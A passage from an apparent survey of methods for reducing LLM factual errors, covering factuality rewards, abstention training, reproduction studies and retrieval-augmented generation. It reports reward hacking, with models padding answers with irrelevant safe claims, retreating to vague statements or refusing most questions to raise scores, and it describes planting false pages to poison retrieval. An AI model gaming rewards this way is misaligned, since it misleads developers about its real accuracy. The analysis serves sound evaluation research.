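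Some of the lost information remains inside the model. The spread of probabilities at the final layer separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B. A classifier reading the middle layers of Mistral-7B did about as well after ten passes of DPO as before, at 0.77 and 0.75. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that the internal signs of truth persist. Less aggressive training also left more of the uncertainty visible in the model's outputs. On confident answers, agreement among five samples scored 0.51 after standard DPO and 0.66 after DPO with a capped margin.

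## Training a model directly for factual accuracy

A developer can keep the preference-tuning algorithms and replace the judge's choice with a check of the facts. For short questions, the check compares the answer with an answer key. For longer responses, a program splits the text into claims, retrieves documents and counts the claims that the documents support. F-DPO kept ordinary preference pairs and added a factuality label to them. The methods below use the result of the check as a reward, so a confident tone does not increase it.

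The reward is still only a proxy for truth, since the documents may omit a true claim or contain a false one. The developer also has to choose how to score abstentions and whether long answers should score higher than short ones. These choices shape a model's behaviour at least as much as the fact-checking does.

### Ranking answers by the share of supported claims

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 70B with DPO on two kinds of preference pair. For the first kind, the model picks out instructions that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee but not one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. It writes several answers to each, and a checker calculates what share of each answer's claims the retrieved documents support. The answers with the highest and lowest shares become the winner and loser. The second kind ranks answers by how well they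 follow the instruction, to keep the model helpful.

On 183 biographies, the documents supported 47.9% of FLAME's claims, compared with 42.3% for a model trained with the standard pipeline. Unsupported claims fell from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography, and supported claims rose slightly. On AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge preferred FLAME's answers to the standard model's 51.2% of the time, so the gain in accuracy did not seem to reduce helpfulness. The instruction-following pairs helped maintain that helpfulness. When Lin and colleagues trained the standard fine-tuned model on only the factual pairs, 47.1% of its claims were supported, but its win rate dropped to 40.8% and it wrote about five fewer supported claims per biography.

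The untuned Llama-2 70B, given five sample biographies to imitate, did better than any of these models. It scored 53.1%, with 13.5 unsupported claims per biography. FLAME therefore recovered only part of the accuracy lost in standard tuning.

### How accurate training data can cause errors

FLAME also changes the supervised stage. For factual instructions, the model learns from its own answers instead of human ones, even where the human ones are better. This choice is based on a pilot study with Llama-2 7B. When the model wrote biographies unaided, 39.1% of its claims were supported, compared with 55.4% when it had retrieved documents. Yet after training on the biographies written with retrieval, the model scored 35.7%, lower than the 37.9% it reached after training on its unaided ones.

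DPO lowered the score much further, to 23.5%, when the retrieval-written biographies were the winners and the unaided ones were the losers. Unsupported claims reached 34.9 per biography. When Lin and colleagues ranked the model's own biographies against each other, the score rose to 41.6%. Their explanation is that the retrieval-written biographies contained facts the model did not have, so it could learn to write the same kinds of details about new people but could not supply the correct facts.

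Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of examples, sampled many answers, and called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

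The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when performance on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did little harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had memorised everything. A model trained only on unknown facts then answered 25.8% of the test questions correctly, down from 37.5% at the early stopping point. On questions that the base model had always answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Fifty passes over well-known facts left that figure at 98.4%. Across all the runs, a simple formula fitted the results well:

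accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

Both quantities are shares of the training set. Gekhman and colleagues treated falling accuracy as the sign of hallucination. They did not study preference tuning, but the FLAME pilot suggests that the problem occurs there too.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two findings that may help explain why fine-tuning on new facts causes factual errors. When a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, its answer resembles the answers it was trained to give for unfamiliar examples. And after a model learns a new fact, the words of that fact become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts from the training data avoids most of the harm. Reinforcement learning largely avoids the problem because the model learns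 from answers it has just written itself.

### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave a response a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the response and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. They call this the Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward. The checker, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole response at once instead of splitting it into claims, which makes training two to four times as fast.

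The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt. Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. As in RLHF, a penalty discourages large departures from the starting model.

An all-or-nothing reward discourages the model from including doubtful claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, a response with 5 claims earns the reward 77% of the time, and one with 30 claims 21% of the time. Adding a claim can never raise the reward, and answering "I don't know" always earns the full 1.

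Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the larger one, the average share of unsupported claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions. Right answers fell by only about two percentage points, so nearly all the new abstentions replaced errors. When Chen and colleagues told the model to guess, it answered 20.6% of the questions correctly, against 20.2% before training, so it had not lost the facts. Its AlpacaEval score fell slightly, from 54.7 to 53.9.

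No other method here achieved gains this large with so little loss, but two features of the experiment make the gains look better than they are. Chen and colleagues stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, so the benchmarks used to show that the model kept its skills also helped to select it. The result also depends on the penalty for departing from the starting model. In one test with a weak penalty, the model maximised its reward by writing very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this.

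The reward also penalizes a claim only if the retrieved pages contradict it, so an invented detail about someone obscure will pass if the pages don't mention it. The models do not seem to have relied on this loophole, because the error rate still fell in the tests on long answers, which counted unsupported claims as errors.

### Scoring abstention separately

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short answer a reward of +1 if it is right, 0 if the model abstains and −1 if it is wrong. A GRPO group might contain one abstention and three wrong answers. A two-way reward, which gives −1 to anything but a right answer, would score all four the same, so the model would learn nothing from the group. With the three-way reward, the group's average is −0.75, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. If right answers outnumber wrong ones in the group, the average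 is above zero and abstention becomes less likely.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over four sets of questions. The abstention figures are what remains after right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without retrieved documents** | | | |
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
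| **With retrieved documents** | | | |
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

A model trained with the three-way reward gives 6 to 8 percentage points fewer right answers than one trained with the two-way reward, but well under half as many wrong ones. The paper's headline measure, right answers minus wrong answers, rose from 5.3 to 37.2 on the CRAG question set. This measure is the same as the average reward used in training, so a large rise was to be expected. The separate figures for right and wrong answers are more informative.

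An older approach, R-Tuning, uses supervised fine-tuning to teach abstention. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". For Qwen2.5-7B without documents, this reduced wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%, but right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%. TruthRL had a similar share of wrong answers (12.9%) and almost twice as many right ones (18.6%).

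Raising the reward for abstaining reduces wrong answers but also right ones. On CRAG with documents, Wei and colleagues got 15% abstentions and 27% wrong answers when an abstention earned −0.5, and 34% abstentions and 16% wrong answers when it earned +0.5. Right answers fell from about 58% to 51%. How high to set the reward depends on how much harm an error would do in the task.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a more generous scale, with 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. It adds a point for correct formatting and up to a point for the share of facts in the model's written reasoning that a knowledge base supports. The paper tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult set of short factual questions. After training, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and refusals doubled from 20.3% to 40.7%.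 These percentages imply that the model got five questions right both before and after training.

The paper attributes the improvement to checking the reasoning, but its comparisons suggest that it came from rewarding refusals. The model was wrong 80.7% of the time when trained with the fact score but no reward for the answer, and 60.7% of the time when trained with the answer reward but no fact score, which is close to the full method's error rate. When refusals lost a point instead of earning one, the error rate went back up to 78.7%.

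Ren and colleagues also trained the same model with TruthRL's reward, a rough outside test of that method. Wrong answers fell to 61.0%, refusals rose to 37.7%, and the model got four questions right. The reduction in errors carried over, but the model answered so few questions correctly before training that it is hard to judge whether TruthRL preserves right answers.

### What happened when others repeated the experiments

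In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods: FLAME, KnowRL, FactAlign, FactGRPO and FAITH. FactAlign labels whole responses and individual sentences as desirable or undesirable according to their factual support. FactGRPO rewards supported claims in long answers. FAITH estimates whether the model has the knowledge to answer a question, adds the estimate to the prompt and sets the reward accordingly. They did not include TruthRL, the Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward or F-DPO.

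None of the five reproduced in full. FLAME's biographies were again better supported than those from standard tuning, but by 2.6 percentage points instead of the original 5.6, and its win rate was 37.7% instead of 51.2%. Amatya and colleagues had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and a retired judge model, which may explain some of the gap. FactAlign's published model beat its starting point, but when Amatya and colleagues applied FactAlign's training to a different model, without part of the original data mixture, that model got worse.

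KnowRL's published model scored 5.71 on SimpleQA, up from 2.00 for the model it was trained from, much as the paper reported. The score is the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. It rose because the model refused 93.0% of the 500 questions after training, up from 10.2%, even though its correct answers fell from nine to two.

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same tests for each. The first three columns of the table show results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other two of these columns. TruthfulQA is the test of common misconceptions.

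| Method | SimpleQA: right | Declined | Wrong | TruthfulQA: right | Claims per biography | Of these, supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 81.2% | 15.4% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 12.0 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 11.7% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 10.6 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 15.5% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 11.3 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 10.1 |
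| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

No method significantly beat the untuned model overall, and FactGRPO and FAITH made it much worse on short questions. On SimpleQA, the models trained with these two methods declined to answer far less often than the untuned model, and nearly all the extra answers were wrong. On TruthfulQA, the share of right answers fell by about 18 percentage points with FactGRPO and 25 with FAITH. The FactGRPO model declined to answer more often there than the untuned model (36.8% against 10.8%).

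Two gains were statistically significant, both on biographies and after removing claims irrelevant to the prompt. FAITH's share of supported claims rose from 28% to 37%, but it had learned to reply in about three words, so its biographies contained only 0.6 claims on average. FactGRPO improved a combined score for accuracy and detail from 0.325 to 0.342. That score depends on how many supported claims count as a complete answer, and the gain was no longer significant when that number was set at 23 instead of 20.

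This is good reason to distrust published gains, but weaker evidence that the methods can't work. The comparison used one 8-billion-parameter model and trained each method once. It trained only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model, and left the original weights unchanged. It ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, so the small effect is weak evidence of how well the full method works. In FactGRPO's original paper, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%. Lin and colleagues consider it essential to train FLAME on the model's own answers, but the comparison's supervised stage used text written by Llama-2 70B and people.

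Different starting models may also explain some of the contrast between Chen and colleagues' large gains and this null result. Llama-3.1 already declined four in five SimpleQA questions, so there was less to gain from teaching it to abstain. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before Chen and colleagues trained it.

### How a factuality reward is gamed

FactGRPO's main reward is S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims in a response and S is the number that the evidence supports. The 1 prevents division by zero when a response contains no claims, but it also rewards padding. A response with five supported claims out of five scores 5/6, or 0.83, while one with 20 out of 20 scores 20/21, or 0.95. Padding can also raise the score of a response that contains an error. Four supported claims out of five score 0.67, but adding 15 safe statements raises this to 19/21, or 0.90, even though the false claim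 remains.

The safe statements can be unrelated to the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The response scored 0.93 for factuality. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. These examples come from a run without the method's relevance term, but that term can add only 0.1, so it would hardly have changed the incentive.

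Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. They present this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. FactGRPO's reward permits that, but the 36% figure doesn't show that it happened. The share was between 36% and 46% for every method that wrote full-length answers, including those with quite different rewards, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. It also wrote fewer claims than the untuned model. The 36% figure may also be too high, because on the claims where two human annotators agreed with each other, they agreed with only 55% of the automatic "irrelevant" labels.

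Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that models exploit such rewards. As a comparison for their method, they trained Qwen3-8B to raise VeriScore, a measure based on the share of supported claims. Unsupported claims fell almost as much as with the all-or-nothing reward, but the AlpacaEval score dropped from 54.7 to 42.2 because the model had moved towards general statements that were hard to get wrong but not very useful.

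Training a model on a reward does not always raise its score on that reward. Amatya and colleagues scored each method's outputs with the other methods' rewards and found that FLAME's reward gave the untuned model's answers higher scores than FLAME's own. Reporting the number of claims and the abstention rate next to any factuality score would reveal most of these problems, because padding, refusals to answer and one-word answers all change those figures.

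### Does training for reasoning add errors?

Many developers improve mathematics and multi-step reasoning with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared models with and without this training and concluded that it greatly increases hallucination. For example, DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3. On HaluEval, where a model chooses between a correct and a false answer, R1 was right 51.8% of the time and V3 70.6%.

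The other comparisons are less convincing. Four of the six pairs involve smaller models trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so they don't test reinforcement learning. Two of these models scored 11.6% and 14.6% on HaluEval, where guessing should give about 50%. They probably scored that low because they often failed to give a usable answer, rather than because they chose the false one. In Li and Ng's results, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also beat GPT-4o on all three tests, by 3 to 8 percentage points. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the study cannot show whether the effect persists in the reasoning models of 2026.

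Li and Ng attribute factual errors to rewards based only on the final answer. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, every attempt earns zero, so training gives it no signal towards a better one. False steps also go unpunished when the final answer happens to be right. They therefore had a checker compare each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages, and trained the model to make contradicted sentences less likely, even in responses that earned a high reward. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on HaluEval rose from 48.0% to 83.0%, and it also improved at mathematics. Ren and colleagues' fact score for reasoning had a much smaller effect, but it added one number to the reward for the whole response and did not identify which sentences were false.

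TruthRL's two-way reward is a cleaner test of rewarding only correct answers, because the model and the questions stay the same. Without documents, training with this reward raised the share of right answers by about 5 percentage points and wrong answers by about 10, and the model stopped abstaining. With documents, wrong answers fell by about 6 points. At least in this experiment, rewarding only correctness added errors when the model lacked the information to answer, because the model learned to guess.

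## How retrieval supplies facts the model lacks

Training can teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know someone's birthday, but the rewards described so far can't teach it a date it never saw. Retrieval can supply the date by finding documents relevant to the request and placing them in the model's input, so the model has to read the date instead of recalling it. Developers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

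### From question to answer

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, such as what a skeleton horse drops when it dies (bones). The document collection is the game's wiki.

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the documents into passages, in this case 2,642 wiki pages into 11,612 passages. Passage length is a compromise. *Adaptive Chunking* (2026) explains that a long passage mixes several topics and so matches no question closely, while a very short one takes up a place in the results but gives the model little information.

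Splitting documents can still be useful even though some models now accept inputs long enough for an entire small collection. *ChunkRank* (2026) points out that cost grows with the length of the input, and models also become less reliable. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the best model fabricated 1.19% of its answers with 32,000 tokens of input, and the median model fabricated about 25%. At 200,000 tokens, every model fabricated at least 10%.

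The program then builds two indexes. One lists the passages that contain each word. The other stores a vector, a long list of numbers, for each passage. An embedding model computes these vectors so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions.

When the question comes in, the program searches both indexes. The usual formula for searching by words, BM25, gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question, with more points for rare words, so "skeleton" counts for more than "what". To search by meaning, the program turns the question into a vector and finds the passages with the closest vectors. This can find a passage that has "leaves behind" where the question has "drops". In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), Lewis, Perez and colleagues got 44.0% of a set of search-engine questions right with meaning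 search and 31.8% with BM25. Word search is often good at names, and BM25 was slightly ahead, at 75.1% to 74.5%, when the task was to check claims full of names.

Many systems therefore merge the two lists, often by reciprocal rank fusion, which Thakur and colleagues also used. This method gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each list, where 60 is a conventional constant. A passage that comes third in one list and fifth in the other scores 1/63 + 1/65, or about 0.031. One that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016, so agreement between the searches counts for more than a single first place. A second model may then rerank the candidates by relevance. The pipeline in *Adaptive Chunking* takes 50 passages from each search, removes duplicates and keeps the reranker's top ten.

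Finally, the program pastes the best passages into the model's input along with the question, often with an instruction to indicate when they don't contain the answer. With the skeleton horse passage in its input, the model is much more likely to write "bones". This works only if the search finds the right passage. With five passages per question, the search in *DeclineCraft* found it 91% of the time.

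### The two-part formula

Lewis and colleagues gave the method its name. Earlier systems had also searched for documents, but mainly to extract short answers from them, whereas theirs could write free text. They described it with a formula in two parts, where x is the question, z a passage and y the answer:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), summed over the highest-ranked passages

The first factor, the probability that the search assigns to a passage, is proportional to e^(d(z)·q(x)), where d(z) and q(x) are the vectors of the passage and the question. The second factor is the probability that the model writes the answer after reading that passage. Suppose the search gives the skeleton horse passage a probability of 0.7 and a passage about ordinary horses 0.3. If the model writes "bones" with probability 0.95 after the first passage and 0.10 after the second, the total probability of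 "bones" is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.70.

The system searched the December 2018 version of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. The question encoder and the answering model were trained together, without labels for which passage was the right one. Training raised a passage's score when it made the correct answer more probable. The answering model had only 400 million parameters, but with retrieval the system got 44.5% of the search-engine questions right, compared with 34.5% for an 11-billion-parameter model without retrieval.

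Most current systems skip the sum and give the model all the passages at once. The formula still shows that a wrong answer can come from the search or from the model. Like the Bradley–Terry formula for preferences, it has no term for truth. The first factor measures how well a passage fits the question, so a false passage can score as high as a true one.

### Searching more than once

A single search fails when the question doesn't contain the words or ideas that would lead to the answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. The answer is *Grave of the Vampire*, but a page about that film may not mention *The Sopranos*, so one search with the original question could easily miss it.

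A model that can search repeatedly would first look up who created the series, then search for that person's films, then compare the release dates. Each query depends on what the last one returned. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes the difference as one of control. In a single lookup, a fixed program searches once and passes the results to the model, while in agentic search the model decides when and where to search and what words to use. Cheng and colleagues gave 15 models the same search tool, and the models averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question. But a mistake at one step, such as picking the wrong person, misdirects every later search.

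### Which errors it can remove

Retrieval is best suited to facts that are rare, recent or private. A base model tends to get a birthday wrong if it appears on only one web page, but a search needs only that page. A model also can't have learned about events after its training ended, or the contents of a patient record its developer never had. In each case, adding the document to the collection makes the fact available without retraining.

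Retrieval helps less when the difficulty is in the reasoning. To say how many cyclists have won all three of the major women's tours in the same year, a model has to cross-reference several lists of winners, and it can make mistakes even when it has every list. A model may also ignore a retrieved passage. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* that it may also answer correctly and then add details that the passage never mentions. And if the source is false, or no document answers the question, reading the retrieved text correctly won't produce the right answer.

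### The same models with and without search

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent comparison in *HalluHard*. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested models had to cite sources for their factual claims. A judge model then looked up each sampled claim and counted it as a hallucination if the cited source was wrong or did not support the claim. For programming, it instead counted each response that contained an invented package or function. The table gives hallucination rates for two models from late 2025.

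| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking), no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking), web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search cut the average by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2 and by half for Opus 4.5. With search, the rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2 in law and Opus 4.5 in programming, but each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses, so those rises could be due to chance.

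These are rates of unsupported claims, so a true statement with a bad citation counts as a hallucination. That is a harsh test for a model without search, which has to cite from memory, and part of the improvement with search comes from better citations. On the research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. The share whose content the source did not support fell proportionally less, from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5.

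One reason for the remaining errors, according to Fan and colleagues, is that many research papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. The models therefore cited papers whose details they couldn't check. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopaedia-style pages, which it could read, much more often than GPT-5.2 did, and Fan and colleagues think this is partly why it did better.

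Search helps much more on short questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) created *SimpleQA Verified* by cleaning up SimpleQA and cutting it from 4,326 questions to 1,000. Without tools, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% correctly and GPT-5 answered 50.9%. They report that performance with tools is nearly perfect, but give no figures. On the original SimpleQA, GPT-5 with thinking and web search reached 95.1%.

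The choice of questions exaggerates the benefit of retrieval. Every question came with web pages that contain the answer, and Haas and colleagues preferred questions that leading models had got wrong from memory. The test therefore leaves out most of what models already know and most of what the web can't answer. It does show that current models rarely fail to find and copy a single published fact.

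Cheng and colleagues tested memory and search separately, as two of the four parts of the FACTS suite. The memory test has 2,104 questions that can be answered from Wikipedia and that five open-weight models all got wrong. The search test has 1,884 questions, many of which take several linked facts to answer.

| Model | Right from memory | Right with search | Declined with search | Wrong with search |
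|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 22.5% | 9.6% |

The spread between models is more informative than the difference between columns, which doesn't give the effect of search because the questions differ. The 15 models scored from 15.8% to 76.4% on the memory test but only from 60.0% to 83.8% on the search test. A small model with a poor memory trails the others by much less when it can look things up. GPT-5 mini was wrong less often than Gemini 3 Pro because it declined to answer far more questions.

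Cheng and colleagues made one direct comparison of models with and without search while building the search test. They rewrote simple questions to need an extra step, for example by replacing "John Lennon" with "Yoko Ono's spouse". The Gemini models available at the time got 30% of these right without search and 38% with it. This gain is far smaller than the one on SimpleQA, although newer models that search several times would probably do better.

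### When the passages don't contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a definition to separate the search's failures from the model's. The context is sufficient for a question if the retrieved passages contain everything needed to give a definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passage adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

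A developer can apply the definition without knowing the right answer, because it doesn't require the answer in the passages to be true. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. The table shows what five models from 2024 did on the 52 of these cases where the context was insufficient. The last column shows how often each model was wrong on the other 63, where the context was sufficient.

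| Model | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Sufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |

All five models abstained at least half the time, but they also guessed often, and most of their guesses were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made very few mistakes when the passages contained the answer but many when they didn't, so being good at using the passages did not guarantee that it would notice when the answer was missing. With only 52 cases, the models' ranking is not very reliable.

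On larger sets of questions, models correctly answered 35 to 62% of those with insufficient context. They had learned some of the answers in training, guessed correctly on some yes-or-no questions, and filled in a missing step from memory on others. Blocking every answer when the context is insufficient would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to answer. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10%.

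They also argue that retrieval makes models less willing to abstain. When they added documents, abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But these figures cover all questions, including the many that the documents answered, on which a model should stop abstaining. When Mistral 7B, a smaller model, was given documents for questions that need several linked facts, its abstentions fell from 29.8% to 11.8%, but its right answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8% and its wrong answers fell slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4%.

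A better test uses only questions that nothing in the collection can answer, and *DeclineCraft* includes 300 of these. Thakur and colleagues froze the wiki at March 2025 and asked about things added to it later, such as how much protection copper horse armour gives. They also checked whether models could have learned the answers in training. The correct response is to admit not knowing. Llama 3.3 70B abstained when given documents, but without them it invented a value of 8 points, when the true value is 4. Qwen3 32B, with documents and thinking switched on, said that the item did not exist and so gave 0 points. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure, because an item missing from an old collection may still exist.

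In 38 of 40 combinations of model and thinking setting, a single lookup significantly increased correct abstention compared with no documents. This is the opposite of what Joren and colleagues suggest, and it is stronger evidence because the model should have abstained on every question counted. Passages that list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour but not copper seem to help a model detect what is missing.

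Letting the model request up to two more rounds of search undid some of the benefit. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 combinations, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Supplying ten passages instead of five also reduced abstention. One plausible reason is that related text can look like an answer. Each question opened with a short scenario, such as a player riding across the plains, which drew in passages about riding. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, abstention rose in all ten models they tested. Accuracy rose so little partly because the first search in this test had usually found the right passage. Repeated searching can help more on questions like the one about *The Sopranos*.

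Models can also fail to notice that a fact is missing when the whole collection is in the input and no search is needed. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes a test in which half the questions concerned facts that the documents did not contain. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95.1% of the answerable questions correctly but made up answers to 17.3% of the unanswerable ones. GLM-4.5 did only slightly better on the answerable questions, at 96.7%, but made up answers to just 2.1% of the unanswerable ones.

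### Faults in the collection

A collection can contain a clear but outdated answer. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. Their system correctly named 68% of the 2018 office-holders with the 2018 version of Wikipedia, but only 4% with the 2016 version. Replacing the collection was enough to update the answers, but until someone does that, the system will give the old name and a source that supports it. An outdated page can even count as sufficient context under the definition by Joren and colleagues. Dates on documents help only if the search or the model uses them.

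Sources also contradict each other, even on simple matters. Haas and colleagues compared sources for 1,218 SimpleQA questions and dropped 12% of them, although at least two people had supplied a web page for each one. They dropped 101 because the question was ambiguous or the sources gave different answers, and another 44 because the numbers differed by more than 5%. Joren and colleagues treat contradictory passages as insufficient context. A model given such passages should report the disagreement or abstain, unless something in the passages settles it, but it can't detect the disagreement if the search returns only one side.

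Planted documents are harder to deal with because someone wrote them to be retrieved. Anyone who can add a page to the collection can copy the likely wording of a question and follow it with a false answer. On the open web, anyone can do this. Such a page would score well in both word and meaning search, for the same reasons a good page does. If several planted pages agree, the passages won't look contradictory. Obscure subjects are the most exposed because few accurate pages compete with the planted ones, and those are also the subjects on which a model most needs retrieval.

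One defence is to rank sources by quality as well as relevance. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first answers from memory and stops if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise it identifies the subject, searches trusted archives for that subject, and turns to the open web only if the archives don't produce a well-supported answer. If the web search also fails, the system returns an apology instead of an answer. On 650 questions, a judge model usually preferred the system's answers to those the same 8-billion-parameter model gave without retrieval. The rate was highest, at 83.7%, on questions about who held a post between given dates.

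That comparison shows the value of the whole system but not how much the ranking contributed, because it included no version that searched all sources equally. The system also tended to go along with false premises in questions, which better sources alone do not prevent. Searching trusted archives first should keep out planted pages when an archive covers the subject, but otherwise the system falls back on the open web, where those pages are. Even a highly trusted source can contain false statements. Mistakes in a hospital's own records, for example, would rank as high as the rest of the records.

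## Whether an answer follows its sources

A model can be given a correct, current passage and still answer wrongly, because it misreads the passage or ignores it and answers from memory. Answers from memory are harder to notice than misreadings because many of them are true.

Suppose a hospital's assistant is meant to answer from the hospital's own guidelines, which give no starting dose for metformin. If the assistant says 500 mg, the answer matches common practice, but the staff will take it for the hospital's rule. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) calls this a grounding violation, meaning an answer that the document collection does not support, whether or not it is true. The paper traces most grounding violations to leakage from memory, where the model presents a fact it learned in training as if it came from the documents. When the memory is wrong or missing,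 the same habit produces a factual error.

### Questions the documents cannot answer

An accuracy score does not distinguish between facts a model retrieved and facts it remembered. To separate them, Do Rosario and colleagues used "canaries", questions whose answers were missing from the documents. They collected one web page for each of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and loaded the same pages into three commercial retrieval products. When they checked the pages, they found that 18 lacked the answer. They did not fill these gaps, so a product that answers only from its documents should decline all 18 questions.

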